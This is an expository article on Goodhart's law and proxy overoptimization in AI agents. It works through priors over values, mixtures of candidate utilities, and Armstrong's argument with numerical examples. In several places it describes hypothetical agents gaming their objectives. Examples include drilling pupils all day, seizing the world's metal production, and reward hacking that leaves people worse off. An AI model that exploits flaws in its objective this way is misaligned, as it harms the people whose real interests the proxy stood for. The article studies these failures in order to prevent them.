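# Building designers' knowledge of overoptimization into an AI agent's prior over values

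## What is a proxy, and why does optimizing one hard go wrong?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designers must give it that goal in a form a machine can use, usually a score. The agent predicts the results of each available course of action, scores them, and takes the course that scores highest. But a score that people can write down almost never matches exactly what they want, and an agent that pursues it hard enough can ruin what the score was meant to represent. Economists, who encountered this problem long before AI researchers did, call it Goodhart's law. In AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, some researchers propose building designers' advance knowledge of this problem into the agent's goal.

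### Utility, proxy and gap

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose a school lets a software agent set its timetable. The parents, pupils and teachers want the children to be well educated, which covers reading and arithmetic but also curiosity, the ability to argue a point, enough sleep and some friends. The true utility, U, scores outcomes by all of this, with the right weight on each part. Nobody can write U down, so the school tells the agent to maximize the average mark on the year-end test. That average is a proxy utility, V, a simpler function that stands in for U. The gap between them, W = U − V, consists of whatever the test misses or wrongly credits, and the agent does not know W.

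Such stand-ins are common. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming) mentions step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. A proxy can leave out some of the features that matter, as the test does. It can also include them all but give them the wrong weights, or track something that nobody values for itself but that has tended to accompany what they do value.

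*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that proxies play a different role for AI systems than for employees. A company's owners and its manager both know roughly what a successful company is, but success is hard to measure, so the owners use the share price to keep the manager in line. With an AI system, the difficulty is defining the true goal U at all, and the proxy V can't keep the agent in line because V is its entire motivation. Owners who give a manager a long and complicated goal give a better-informed person more room to misbehave. An AI system has no private interest to pursue, so Armstrong concludes that designers can safely give it their best guess at U together with all their doubts about that guess.

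When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the largest total. If a new teaching method has a one in four chance of raising the average mark to 80 and otherwise leaves it at 48, its expected score is 56. An agent that maximizes V therefore prefers it to a method that yields 50 for certain.

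### What happens when the push gets harder

Optimizing a proxy a little often does some good. Pupils who have never seen a test paper probably benefit from a few hours of practice. The harm comes when hours run short and the agent starts to raise marks by sacrificing things that the marks don't measure.

Neth works through a small case in which true utility is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), U = x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, V = x. An agent starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where U is 6, and raises x, reducing y only when it must. It can reach x ≈ 3.58 without reducing y, which raises U to about 6.58. Beyond that point, more happiness requires less beauty. At x = 4, y has dropped to 2 and U is back at 6. When x reaches its maximum of about 4.25, y is 0 and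 U is about 4.25. The highest attainable U is about 6.64, with x and y equal. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that true utility falls, which in this example begins at x ≈ 3.58, while the proxy can still rise. Pushing the proxy to its maximum doesn't always leave the agent worse off than where it started, though. From x = 2 and y = 2, the same process raises U from 4 to about 4.25.

The slide to zero is an instance of a theorem that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020): if every feature of the world takes resources and the proxy ignores some features, then maximizing the proxy drives each ignored feature to its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose that the agent has maximized V while some ignored feature is still above its lowest value. Lowering that feature a little leaves V unchanged and frees resources, which the agent can use to raise a feature that V does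 count. That would increase V, so V was not at its maximum. In the school example, the agent can keep raising marks as long as any hours of music or sleep remain.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The newsletter essay *goodhart as epistemologist* explains what prompted the remark. One measure of the money supply had a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity, but the relation broke down when policymakers tried to steer prices and activity by targeting that measure.

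Most people know Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, a later wording that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern (1997). The paper also retells how the French administration in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Strathern's wording is a little too broad, as the newsletter essay points out. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. Goodhart's remark concerned measures that stand in for the inner state of a complicated system, which nobody can observe directly. A child's education is surely such a state.

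Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the link between proxy and goal.

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the pupil with the best mark out of a thousand has probably learned a lot and probably also had a lucky day.
- Extremal: a hard push on the proxy leads into conditions where the old relation no longer holds, as when a school that has only ever varied test practice between one and three hours a week moves to thirty.
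- Causal: the optimizer's own intervention breaks the relation, as when a school raises marks by teaching tricks for multiple-choice papers or by rewriting the grades.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as the Hanoi rat catchers did, or as teachers would if their pay depended on marks that they award themselves.

The four kinds often occur together but differ in how much harm they do. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable. In their simple model, where the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, a higher proxy still means a higher goal on average, though the gain is smaller than the proxy indicates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this kind with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. The team will miss some good players but will hardly be worse than one picked at random. The extremal kind is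 more alarming, because a system's behavior can change sharply, with little or no warning, once it leaves familiar conditions.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a related distinction between a weak law, under which overoptimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how probable very large discrepancies are. Long tails favor the harmful case. An agent therefore needs to know that W exists and, above all, how W behaves at the extremes, where the agent has the least data.

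### Many candidate utilities make one utility

An agent that does not know U can still have a prior over values, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible true utilities before it sees any evidence. In the school, suppose there are only two candidates. Under U₁, the test captures everything that matters, so U₁ is the same as V and the gap is zero. Under U₂, marks count for little without curiosity and rest. The agent can choose among three policies, or courses of action. The default policy leaves the timetable as it was. The maximizing policy scores highest on V, which here means test drill all day. The third policy adds some extra practice to an otherwise ordinary week. The scores are invented.

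| Timetable | U₁ (= V) | U₂ | Average, prior 90/10 | Average, prior 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Drill all day | 90 | 10 | 82 | 58 |
| Some extra practice | 70 | 60 | 69 | 66 |

If the agent assigns 90% probability to U₁ and 10% to U₂, drilling all day has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82, and the agent drills all day. At 60% and 40%, it chooses some extra practice instead. It switches when the probability of U₁ drops below 5/7.

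Each average column is itself a utility function, since it assigns one number to each outcome, and the agent maximizes that number. In general, if the candidates U₁, U₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, an agent that cannot learn anything further about which candidate is true behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is the mixture, the probability-weighted average M = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …. An agent that handles uncertainty about values this way still maximizes just as much as before, but it maximizes a different function.

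Averaging over possible utility functions also doesn't guarantee a compromise between them. The comments under Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) discuss an agent that gives equal odds to a utility function that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. An object that serves as both scores a full point whichever function is true, while a plain paperclip or staple has an expected score of half a point. The agent therefore makes the combined object as long as it takes less than twice the resources of the plain object that takes fewer. If it takes more than that, the agent makes only that plain object and ignores the other possibility.

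The mixture also depends on how the candidate utility functions are scaled. Decision theorists normally treat a utility function's zero point and unit as arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. An agent that is sure of U₂ therefore makes the same choice if every score in the U₂ column is multiplied by ten. For the agent with the 90/10 prior, that multiplication changes the decision, because some extra practice now has the highest average at 123, compared with 95 for leaving the timetable alone and 91 for drilling. Whoever builds a mixture has to decide how the candidates' scales compare as well as how probable each candidate is.

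### Telling the agent what its designers know

The school's designers cannot write down U, but they know something about it. They are fairly sure, say, that a school that drills all day educates children worse than one that leaves its timetable alone. In the table, this is false under U₁, since 90 is more than 50, but true under U₂. The designers' knowledge is therefore evidence against U₁, and an agent that receives it should shift its probabilities toward U₂. If the evidence is six times as likely under U₂ as under U₁, odds of nine to one in favor of U₁ shrink to three to two, which is the 60/40 prior, and the agent stops drilling. It still maximizes expected utility and has no separate instruction to hold back. Other researchers would add such an instruction, for example by having the agent pick at random among the better ordinary actions instead of taking the single best one.

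The debate over this idea took place mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Armstrong opened it in 2018 with *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, in which he defended ordinary expected-utility maximization "as long as we properly account for all our uncertainty and all our knowledge". His post on the closest unblocked strategy followed in April 2019. Demski, also an alignment researcher, replied that June that an average of not-quite-right functions is just another not-quite-right function. He was partly correcting his own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, defeats the regressional kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* makes the same suggestion, "just use Bayes". In October 2019 Armstrong published *All I know is Goodhart*, which derives what an agent should do if it knows only that maximizing its proxy is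 bad. In his last post in the exchange, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (July 2021), he compares mixtures with more pessimistic ways of combining utilities and concedes that the problem remains wherever the designers have missed a key variable.

In the 2023 *AISC team report*, researchers argue that an agent would avoid Goodhart's law, as far as its knowledge allowed, if it could put all the available information about its goals into one ideal set of probabilities and maximize expected utility over it. They doubt that any real agent could do so, because priors are hard to specify. The best-scoring actions also usually lie far from the situations in which the designers have seen how the proxy performs, so the agent has little to go on there except the prior.

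The proposal's value depends on whether the added knowledge makes the agent cautious and whether that knowledge is correct and complete. In the school, it made the agent cautious only because it was strong enough. Had it left the agent 80% sure of U₁, the agent would still have drilled all day. The knowledge could also be incomplete. If both candidates leave out sleep, the agent has no reason to protect it under any prior over them, and it will choose a 5 a.m. start if that raises the average in the last column, even though the children lose sleep.

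## When is it true that maximizing a single candidate utility is bad?

The school's designers were fairly sure that drilling all day does harm. The proposal works only if beliefs of that kind are true, and for some goals they are false. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square or stay where it is. It has two candidate utilities. The left utility gives a point for each turn spent in the left square, and the right utility gives a point for each turn spent in the right square. The centre square scores nothing under either. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left utility and 49.9% to the right, and it cannot learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

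Hedging would only waste turns here, even though this looks like a case of Goodhart's law because a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the utility for the right square irrelevant. Over 100 turns, a robot that begins in the left square and stays there has an expected score of 50.1. If it spends 50 turns on the left, one crossing the centre and 49 on the right, its expected score is 49.5. If it walks back and forth the whole time, it spends half its turns in the centre and its expected score is only 25.

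Armstrong adds that both sides would accept in advance a policy of committing to the more probable candidate. Suppose a person's utility is the correct one, but she does not yet know whether it will come out as the more probable candidate, with even odds either way. If the robot commits, she has an even chance of getting a point every turn, which averages half a point per turn. If it constantly walks back and forth, she gets a quarter of a point per turn. She would choose commitment, and would object only after learning that her candidate had the 49.9% probability.

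Her agreement depends on the even odds. Suppose her values are complicated and the robot's prior favors simple candidates, so that nine times in ten it gives her true utility the lower probability. Commitment then gives her an average of a tenth of a point per turn, which is worse than walking back and forth. Armstrong thinks real cases are usually like this, because simple proxies tend to neglect something important. Her agreement also depends on the robot being unable to learn her true utility. Rohin Shah, who commented on the post, points out that an agent that can gather information about the true utility almost always does worse by settling on a best guess. A robot that could learn which square counts in a few turns would score nearly a point per turn.

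The available choices also matter. Armstrong adds a square that scores 0.7 under the left utility and 0.5 under the right, and another with those scores reversed. The first of these squares now has an expected value of 0.60 points per turn, against 0.501 for the far left, so the robot chooses this compromise. It would do the same whenever the left utility's probability was between 50% and 62.5%. If the extra square instead scores 1.5 under the left utility and −0.1 under the right, the robot still goes there, and the person with the right utility ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

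### The mirror-image utility

The robot's candidates favor opposite squares, but a proxy and a true utility usually agree in familiar conditions. *All I know is Goodhart* considers a nail factory whose owners want nails. The true utility U is the number of true nails, and the agent's proxy V is the number of straight pieces of metal. A weak agent raises both, but a powerful one takes control of the world's metal production and makes straight pieces that nobody can use as nails, so V rises and U collapses. A stranger utility is 2V − U, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. The figures here are invented.

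| Factory | Pieces of metal (V) | Nails (U) | Mirror image (2V − U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Somewhat larger | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| In control of the world's metal | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |

If maximizing a proxy V ruins the true utility U, it is excellent for 2V − U. Every utility that a proxy harms has a mirror image like this. If the gap is W = U − V, the true utility is V + W and its mirror image is V − W. For an agent that thinks the two equally probable, expected utility is ½U + ½(2V − U), which is just V. If the agent's whole prior is symmetric in this way, the gaps cancel, and merely knowing that the proxy is imperfect does not stop the agent from maximizing it.

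*The reverse Goodhart problem*, another of Armstrong's posts, separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that maximizing V raises U less than maximizing U would, which is trivially true. The other is that maximizing V hard enough eventually lowers U, which is false for many pairs of utilities. Once U starts to fall, its mirror image rises more than twice as fast as V. Armstrong also gives a less contrived example, in which someone cares about average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. The average can never be lower than the minimum, so if the minimum rises without limit, the average must too. One commenter doubted the example, expecting average welfare to drop if an agent went from caring mostly about the worst-off to caring only about them. Both can be right, since the average may well dip along the way.

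Several commenters thought the mirror image was a cheat because it tracks V only by having V in its definition. One compared this to painting the target around the place where the bullet landed. Armstrong replied that V is easy to define, so U and 2V − U are almost equally hard to define, and complexity can't explain why everyone expects human values to resemble U. Another commenter tried to explain this expectation. They argued that two quantities are normally unrelated unless something ties them together, and that having moved together in familiar conditions is not a strong enough tie. When a powerful optimizer leaves those conditions, the relation breaks down and U drifts back to its average. Where there is a real tie, as between an object's mass and the number of protons and neutrons in it, the proxy holds up much longer.

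This is a good reason to expect U to stop following V, but a weaker reason to expect harm, because a drift back to the average is a loss only for people who are already above it. The designers must therefore add knowledge of their own. For the factory's owners, the substantive part of that knowledge is that they have no use for a world full of metal that isn't nails, which lets them rule out the mirror image.

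### What happens to the features a proxy omits

Scarcity gives designers one reason to rule out the mirror image. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the theorem behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty, that maximizing an incomplete proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest value. The paper's model assumes that people want more of every feature, other things equal, which excludes the mirror image. With U = x + y and V = x, the mirror image is x − y, the utility of someone who dislikes beauty.

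They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. True utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, but the other two are harder to measure, so the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. As the agent maximizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. If no feature can go below zero, the agent finishes with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1. The highest attainable true utility is 20, with 5 of each feature. Choosing a different pair of features for the proxy doesn't help.

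Even so, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". In an example from Neth, U = x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below zero, the agent ends at y = 5 and x = 0. U is then 10, the highest attainable value, because the resources add more utility when used for y than for the omitted feature x.

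To exclude such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that reach at least that level is bounded in every direction. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result either exceeds the resource limit or falls below that level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, maximizing the proxy pushes true utility below any given level if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

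Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet an agent that starts with 2 of each still comes out slightly ahead, because beauty can't fall below zero. The condition is too strong because no utility function with a lower bound satisfies it, which excludes anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, Neth puts the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the ranking of states is unchanged and the agent does the same damage. Starting from 3 of each, it lowers the score from about 0.998 to 0.986.

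### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every attainable state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value. By the theorem, an agent that maximizes the proxy can never reach any of these states. Happiness and beauty meet the condition, because the best state has about 3.32 of each. But an agent that misses the best state can still improve on the present one, as the agent that starts from 2 of each does.

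Actual Balance is stricter. It requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. When the condition holds, an agent that maximizes the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. In the example, a world without beauty scores at most about 4.25, so the condition holds for a start from 3 of each, which scores 6, and fails for a start from 2 of each. Neth also measures the loss against the best attainable state, where it is about 2.4, and against the starting point, where it can be a gain.

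The school's designers were claiming something very like Actual Balance when they said that drilling all day is worse than the old timetable. Knowing this takes only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one state is than another, so designers can be confident of it without being able to write U down. However, Actual Balance concerns only where the optimization ends, and Neth is clear that the results don't show how soon the harm comes.

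### Knowing that a proxy fails does not say when to stop

A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* constructed a case in which maximizing a proxy first raises true utility and then lowers it below its starting value. True utility is U = x + 2y. In everyone's experience y has always been 10 while x has varied between 1 and 4, so nobody has noticed that y matters, and the proxy is V = x. At present x is 2 and U is 22. The agent raises x to 10, and U rises to 30. But x and y share a pool of resources and can total at most 20, so each further unit of x takes away a unit of y and lowers U by one. At x = 20, y is 0 and U is 20, two less than at the start.

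People in this world are better off than they were at the start until x passes 18, which is eight-ninths of the way. It is true that maximizing V is worse than leaving things alone, but an agent told this would still not know to stop at 10. The commenter lists other possibilities that the agent can't tell apart by looking at V. If the pool had been fully used at the start, the agent should never have started. If the pool had no limit, or if y were worth less than x, it should never stop.

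The designers' knowledge excludes the last two possibilities, since in both of them the maximum of V is better than the starting point, but it does not determine where the agent should stop. Suppose the agent knows the weights 1 and 2 and is uncertain only about the size of the pool. The pool must hold at least 12 for the present state to be possible, and less than 22 for maximizing V to do harm. The right stopping point could then be anywhere from x = 2, where the agent does nothing, to just short of x = 12. To choose a point in that range, the agent needs probabilities for the size of the pool.

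### Which values make the claim true

Whether Actual Balance holds depends on how people value the features and on what they already have. The table shows Neth's example, which uses the plain sum, along with variations on it. In each row the agent maximizes happiness and ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty.

| True utility | Happiness at its maximum | Start from 1 of each | Start from 2 of each | Start from 3 of each |
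|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4.25 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| √x + √y | 2.06 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| x × y | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

With the plain sum, maximizing happiness does harm only from the best of the three starting points. The square roots add diminishing returns (each further unit of a feature is worth less than the one before), so maximizing happiness also does harm when starting from 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the related point that compactness holds, given some technical conditions, if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as a feature grows.

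Even mild diminishing returns change the behavior of Armstrong's robot. He supposes that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points. After a thousand turns on the left, one more is worth about 0.13 points. Future turns also count for a little less than present ones, so that the robot can't put off changing squares forever. As long as neither candidate has zero probability, the best policy then keeps returning to both squares without end.

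The product in the last row makes each feature necessary, since a world without beauty scores zero however happy it is. Maximizing happiness then does harm from any starting point that has some of both. Armstrong gives the example that doubling friendship does not make up for losing all fun. Designers can write utility functions that express this kind of dependence directly, but even if they haven't, knowing that an omitted feature is indispensable is enough for Actual Balance.

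How many outcomes people consider perfect also affects how much error a proxy for their values can contain before it may be catastrophic. In the model of *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), people score each of a finite number of states, with 1 for a perfect state, and a function counts as a proxy if it stays within a set tolerance of those scores. If people regard no state as perfect, any tolerance loose enough to admit something other than the true scores also admits a catastrophic proxy. If they regard 99 states out of 1,000 as perfect, and give at least two other scores to the rest, catastrophic proxies appear only once the tolerance reaches 0.1. The theorem shows that some catastrophic proxy exists, not that every proxy is catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that whether stronger optimization does harm depends on the measure, the available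 choices and the environment.

The remaining factor is the status quo. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* argued that Goodhart's law does harm mainly where things are already unusually good compared with what the universe could contain, as they are for living people. The table partly supports this, since the claim is easier to satisfy when the status quo is better. Another commenter objected with the example of a world where people care only about seeing red and red things are scarce. An agent built to show them red forever could still go wrong, because its designers have to specify whose seeing counts, and a mistake there could lead the agent to show red to itself instead. It would also take resources that people could have used to find red things. That suggests comparing the maximizing policy with what people would achieve without the agent, which may be much better than what they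 have today.

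## How does "maximizing the proxy is bad" change an agent's prior?

Suppose the designers have concluded that, given their values and present situation, an agent that maximized the proxy would leave them worse off than the default policy would. *All I know is Goodhart* treats this as the agent's only information about how the true utility U differs from the proxy V, and starts from U = V + W, where W is the difference. The agent knows V, so it is uncertain about U only because it is uncertain about W, and its prior over U is also a prior over W.

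The subtraction W = U − V only makes sense if U and V share a fixed scale. One commenter thought that the definition also skips the hardest part. If U is how beautiful a particular person finds things, a machine can fit a function to that person's judgements, but nobody can compute how far the function is from U, because the judgements are themselves only measurements of U. That is right, but the derivation uses a probability for each possible W rather than its actual value, so the difficulty moves to those probabilities.

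### Opposite gaps cancel

Armstrong starts from a symmetric prior, in which every gap W and its opposite, −W, are equally probable. Opposite gaps then cancel at every policy, as they did for a single utility and its mirror image, so the agent maximizes V.

The example below uses invented numbers and has three policies and three equally probable gaps. One gap is zero for every policy. The harmful gap is 0 for the default policy, −1 for the moderate policy and −15 for the maximizing policy. The helpful gap is 0, +1 and +15 for the same policies.

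| Policy | V | U with no gap | U with the harmful gap | U with the helpful gap | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Maximizing | 10 | 10 | −5 | 25 | 10 |

The last column matches the V column because the prior is symmetric. The agent chooses the maximizing policy and expects a true utility of 10.

### One fact removes most of the gaps

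Now the designers add their fact. Write π₀ for the default policy and π* for the maximizing policy, and let U(π), V(π) and W(π) stand for expected values under a policy π. The fact is

U(π₀) > U(π*).

Replacing U with V + W on both sides gives

V(π₀) + W(π₀) > V(π*) + W(π*),

and moving the terms around gives

W(π₀) − W(π*) > C, where C = V(π*) − V(π₀).

C is the agent's gain in V from maximizing instead of following the default. It can't be negative, since no policy scores higher on V than π*. So the fact holds exactly when the loss from the gap is greater than C.

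In the example, C is 10. The difference W(π₀) − W(π*) is 0 for the zero gap, 15 for the harmful gap and −15 for the helpful gap, so only the harmful gap remains. With that gap, the true utilities of the three policies are 0, 5 and −5, so the agent chooses the moderate policy.

A gap is a point in a space with one dimension for each policy, so the harmful gap is the point (0, −1, −15). The points where W(π₀) − W(π*) equals C form a plane, or a hyperplane if there are more than three policies. Given the fact, the agent keeps the gaps on one side and discards the rest. A symmetric prior never has more than half its probability on the side that the agent keeps, because if a gap satisfies the condition, its opposite can't. If W(π₀) − W(π*) lies between −C and C, neither satisfies it.

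Any weighted average of gaps on the kept side is also on that side, because the expected value of an average of functions is the average of their expected values. The average of all the surviving gaps, which Armstrong calls W′, therefore satisfies the condition too. An agent that is certain of the fact maximizes V + W′, which ranks the default policy above the maximizing policy π*. So the agent will not choose π*, whatever its prior was, provided that at least one gap survives.

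The fact has this effect because it applies differently to the two policies. If an agent learned instead that V overstates U by 3 points for every policy, it would subtract 3 from each score and go on maximizing. A commenter made a similar point about the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. Correcting for the curse changes the choice only when some estimates are less certain than others. Otherwise, the agent still picks the option that scores best on the proxy.

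### How sure do the designers have to be?

Designers can be wrong about the fact, and a careful agent would treat it as probable instead of certain. Let p be the probability that the fact holds. If it holds, the harmful gap is the real one and the three policies score 0, 5 and −5. If it fails, the zero gap and the helpful gap remain, equally probable, and the policies score 0, 6.5 and 17.5 on average. The expected utilities are then

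moderate: 5p + 6.5(1 − p) = 6.5 − 1.5p,

maximizing: −5p + 17.5(1 − p) = 17.5 − 22.5p.

The moderate policy scores highest when 6.5 − 1.5p > 17.5 − 22.5p, which simplifies to p > 11/21, or about 0.52. The default policy always scores 0 and is never the best. Before the agent hears anything from the designers, p is 1/3, and the two formulas give 6 and 10, as in the table.

The threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. If the agent maximizes when the fact is true, it gets −5 instead of 5 and loses 10. If it holds back when the fact is false, it gets 6.5 instead of 17.5 and loses 11. The agent should therefore hold back when 10p is greater than 11(1 − p). The odds that the fact is true start at 1 to 2 and must rise above 11 to 10, so a warning is enough if it is more than 2.2 times as likely when the fact is true as when it is false.

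The agent in the example was reckless because it gave weight to the helpful gap. Maximizing is worth 25 under that gap, which accounts for most of the 11. If the designers can rule out that gap, as the factory owners ruled out the mirror-image utility, a false alarm loses only 4 points, the difference between 10 and 6, and the threshold drops to 4/14, or about 0.29. The two remaining gaps are equally probable, so p is already one half, and the agent chooses the moderate policy without any warning.

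### What changes when the agent is stronger

A stronger agent finds policies that score higher on V, so C rises and the condition becomes harder to meet. Armstrong presents this as an advantage, because the most powerful agents then face the strongest restrictions on what U could be. That follows if the prior contains severe enough gaps.

Suppose that the maximizing policy in the example reaches V = 20 while the gaps stay the same, so C is now 20. The harmful gap gives a difference of only 15, so the true utility of maximizing under it is 20 − 15 = 5, which is better than the default. No gap in the table satisfies the condition. The agent therefore gives the designers' fact a probability of zero and cannot update on it, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. If the agent treats the designers as fallible, it concludes that they are mistaken, maximizes V and expects 20.

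The designers can prevent this by including a more severe gap, say (0, −1, −25), and its opposite, with a probability of 1% each. If the agent is certain of the fact, that small probability is enough, because only the severe gap is consistent with it, and the true utilities are again 0, 5 and −5. If the agent has only the designers' warning, that warning now has to be more than 141 times as likely when the fact is true as when it is false, compared with 2.2 times before.

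The same thing happens gradually when the prior is smooth. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is no moderate policy and that the difference W(π₀) − W(π*) follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The table shows, for three values of C, what the agent believes and how probable the fact must be before the agent prefers the default policy to the maximizing policy.

| Gain in V from maximizing (C) | Probability of the fact before any warning | Expected harm from maximizing, if the fact is true | Probability needed to prefer the default |
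|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 5.3 | 71% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 3.7 | 85% |
| 30 | 0.13% | 2.8 | 91% |

With a normal distribution, the harm shrinks as the agent gets stronger, because very large gaps are so rare that those meeting the condition only just meet it. An agent with this prior accepts that maximizing is bad but thinks it is only slightly bad, so a small doubt about that fact makes it maximize again. The outcome depends on the tails, as it did in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work on the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. If the chance of a gap larger than C falls only as 1/C², the expected harm equals C and rises from 10 to 20 to 30 as C does.

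The nail factory suggests how to get severe gaps into the prior without guessing at penalties. When the agent controls the world's metal, V is 1,000,000 and U is 0. C is 999,900 and the difference between the gaps is 1,000,000, so the fact holds by a margin of 100, the number of nails that the owners lose. The gap consists of useless pieces of metal, so it grows as the agent gains the power to make more of them. A prior over things that people might want, such as nails, contains gaps of this kind, whereas a prior over fixed corrections to V contains them only if someone made the corrections large enough. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised this worry, asking how an agent that knows only the proxy could begin to estimate the probabilities of the gaps. The commenter added that if designers supplied the correction, they would have to calculate it as a function of the agent's capability.

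The fact can also be false because the agent is too weak. If the agent in the first table could do no better than the moderate policy, that policy would be its maximizing one, and it scores 5 under the harmful gap, which is better than the default. Armstrong suggests defining π* for such an agent as a "miraculous" policy, one that does better on V than the agent could actually achieve, because things go unexpectedly well. The designers can then pass on what they know about extreme optimization to an agent that can't yet carry it out.

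Designers should be more confident in the fact when the agent is more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe most earlier examples of reward hacking (an AI system exploiting a flaw in its objective) as benign, and study the conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent does much worse. Their baseline is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network probably falls over, which is useless but harmless. Under their conditions, a very capable agent that pursues almost any fixed objective defined over outcomes ends up well below this baseline, so Armstrong's fact is true of that agent when the baseline is the default policy. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount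 averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much as the moderate policy does in the table. As agents become more capable, though, those with thin-tailed priors find the fact harder to believe.

### The fact does not locate the true utility

Armstrong says that the effect "isn't enough to converge on a good U". The condition involves only the gaps at the default policy and the maximizing policy. The agent's choice of the moderate policy in the table depended on the −1 in the middle of the harmful gap, and that number came from the prior.

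Now suppose the prior also includes a fourth gap, (0, −8, −15), and its opposite, with all five gaps equally probable. Both harmful gaps satisfy the condition by the same margin, so both remain equally probable. The true utility of the moderate policy is 5 under one and −2 under the other. The average, 1.5, is better than the default policy's 0, so the agent again chooses moderation. If the second harmful gap is the real one, the agent does damage, though less than it would have done by maximizing. If that had been the only harmful gap in the prior, the agent would have stayed with the default policy, even though the designers' fact is the same in all three cases.

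A commenter generalized the point, arguing that unless the gaps are structured so that their values at different policies are related, an agent could pick another policy that scores nearly as high on V and escapes the condition. Someone replied, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". Taken literally, that is correct, since the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit on average.

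Marklund and colleagues show that any fixed-length message from which an agent could have built a proxy must be at least as long, in bits, as the information the proxy contains about the true reward. Under their conditions, an objective that is safe for a very capable agent would require an impractically long message. An agent that has absorbed Armstrong's fact still maximizes one fixed function, V + W′, so the result gives a reason to doubt that the fact can make a very strong agent safe. The result doesn't transfer exactly, because their model assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward already implies, whereas the designers' fact is a comparison of two policies' results and so depends on what the environment allows.

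More comparisons give the agent more information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that applies the same inequality repeatedly. The method treats the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, which corresponds to W, and trains a neural network to estimate the correction. In each round, it finds the policy that maximizes the current proxy, and a person compares that policy's behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one used previously. If the person prefers the reference, the correction at the reference must exceed the correction at the maximizing policy by more than the maximizing policy's advantage on the proxy. This is Armstrong's condition, softened to allow for inconsistent answers. The method then updates the correction and repeats the process with the corrected proxy,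 so each round rules out gaps between the proxy and the true reward that earlier rounds left possible.

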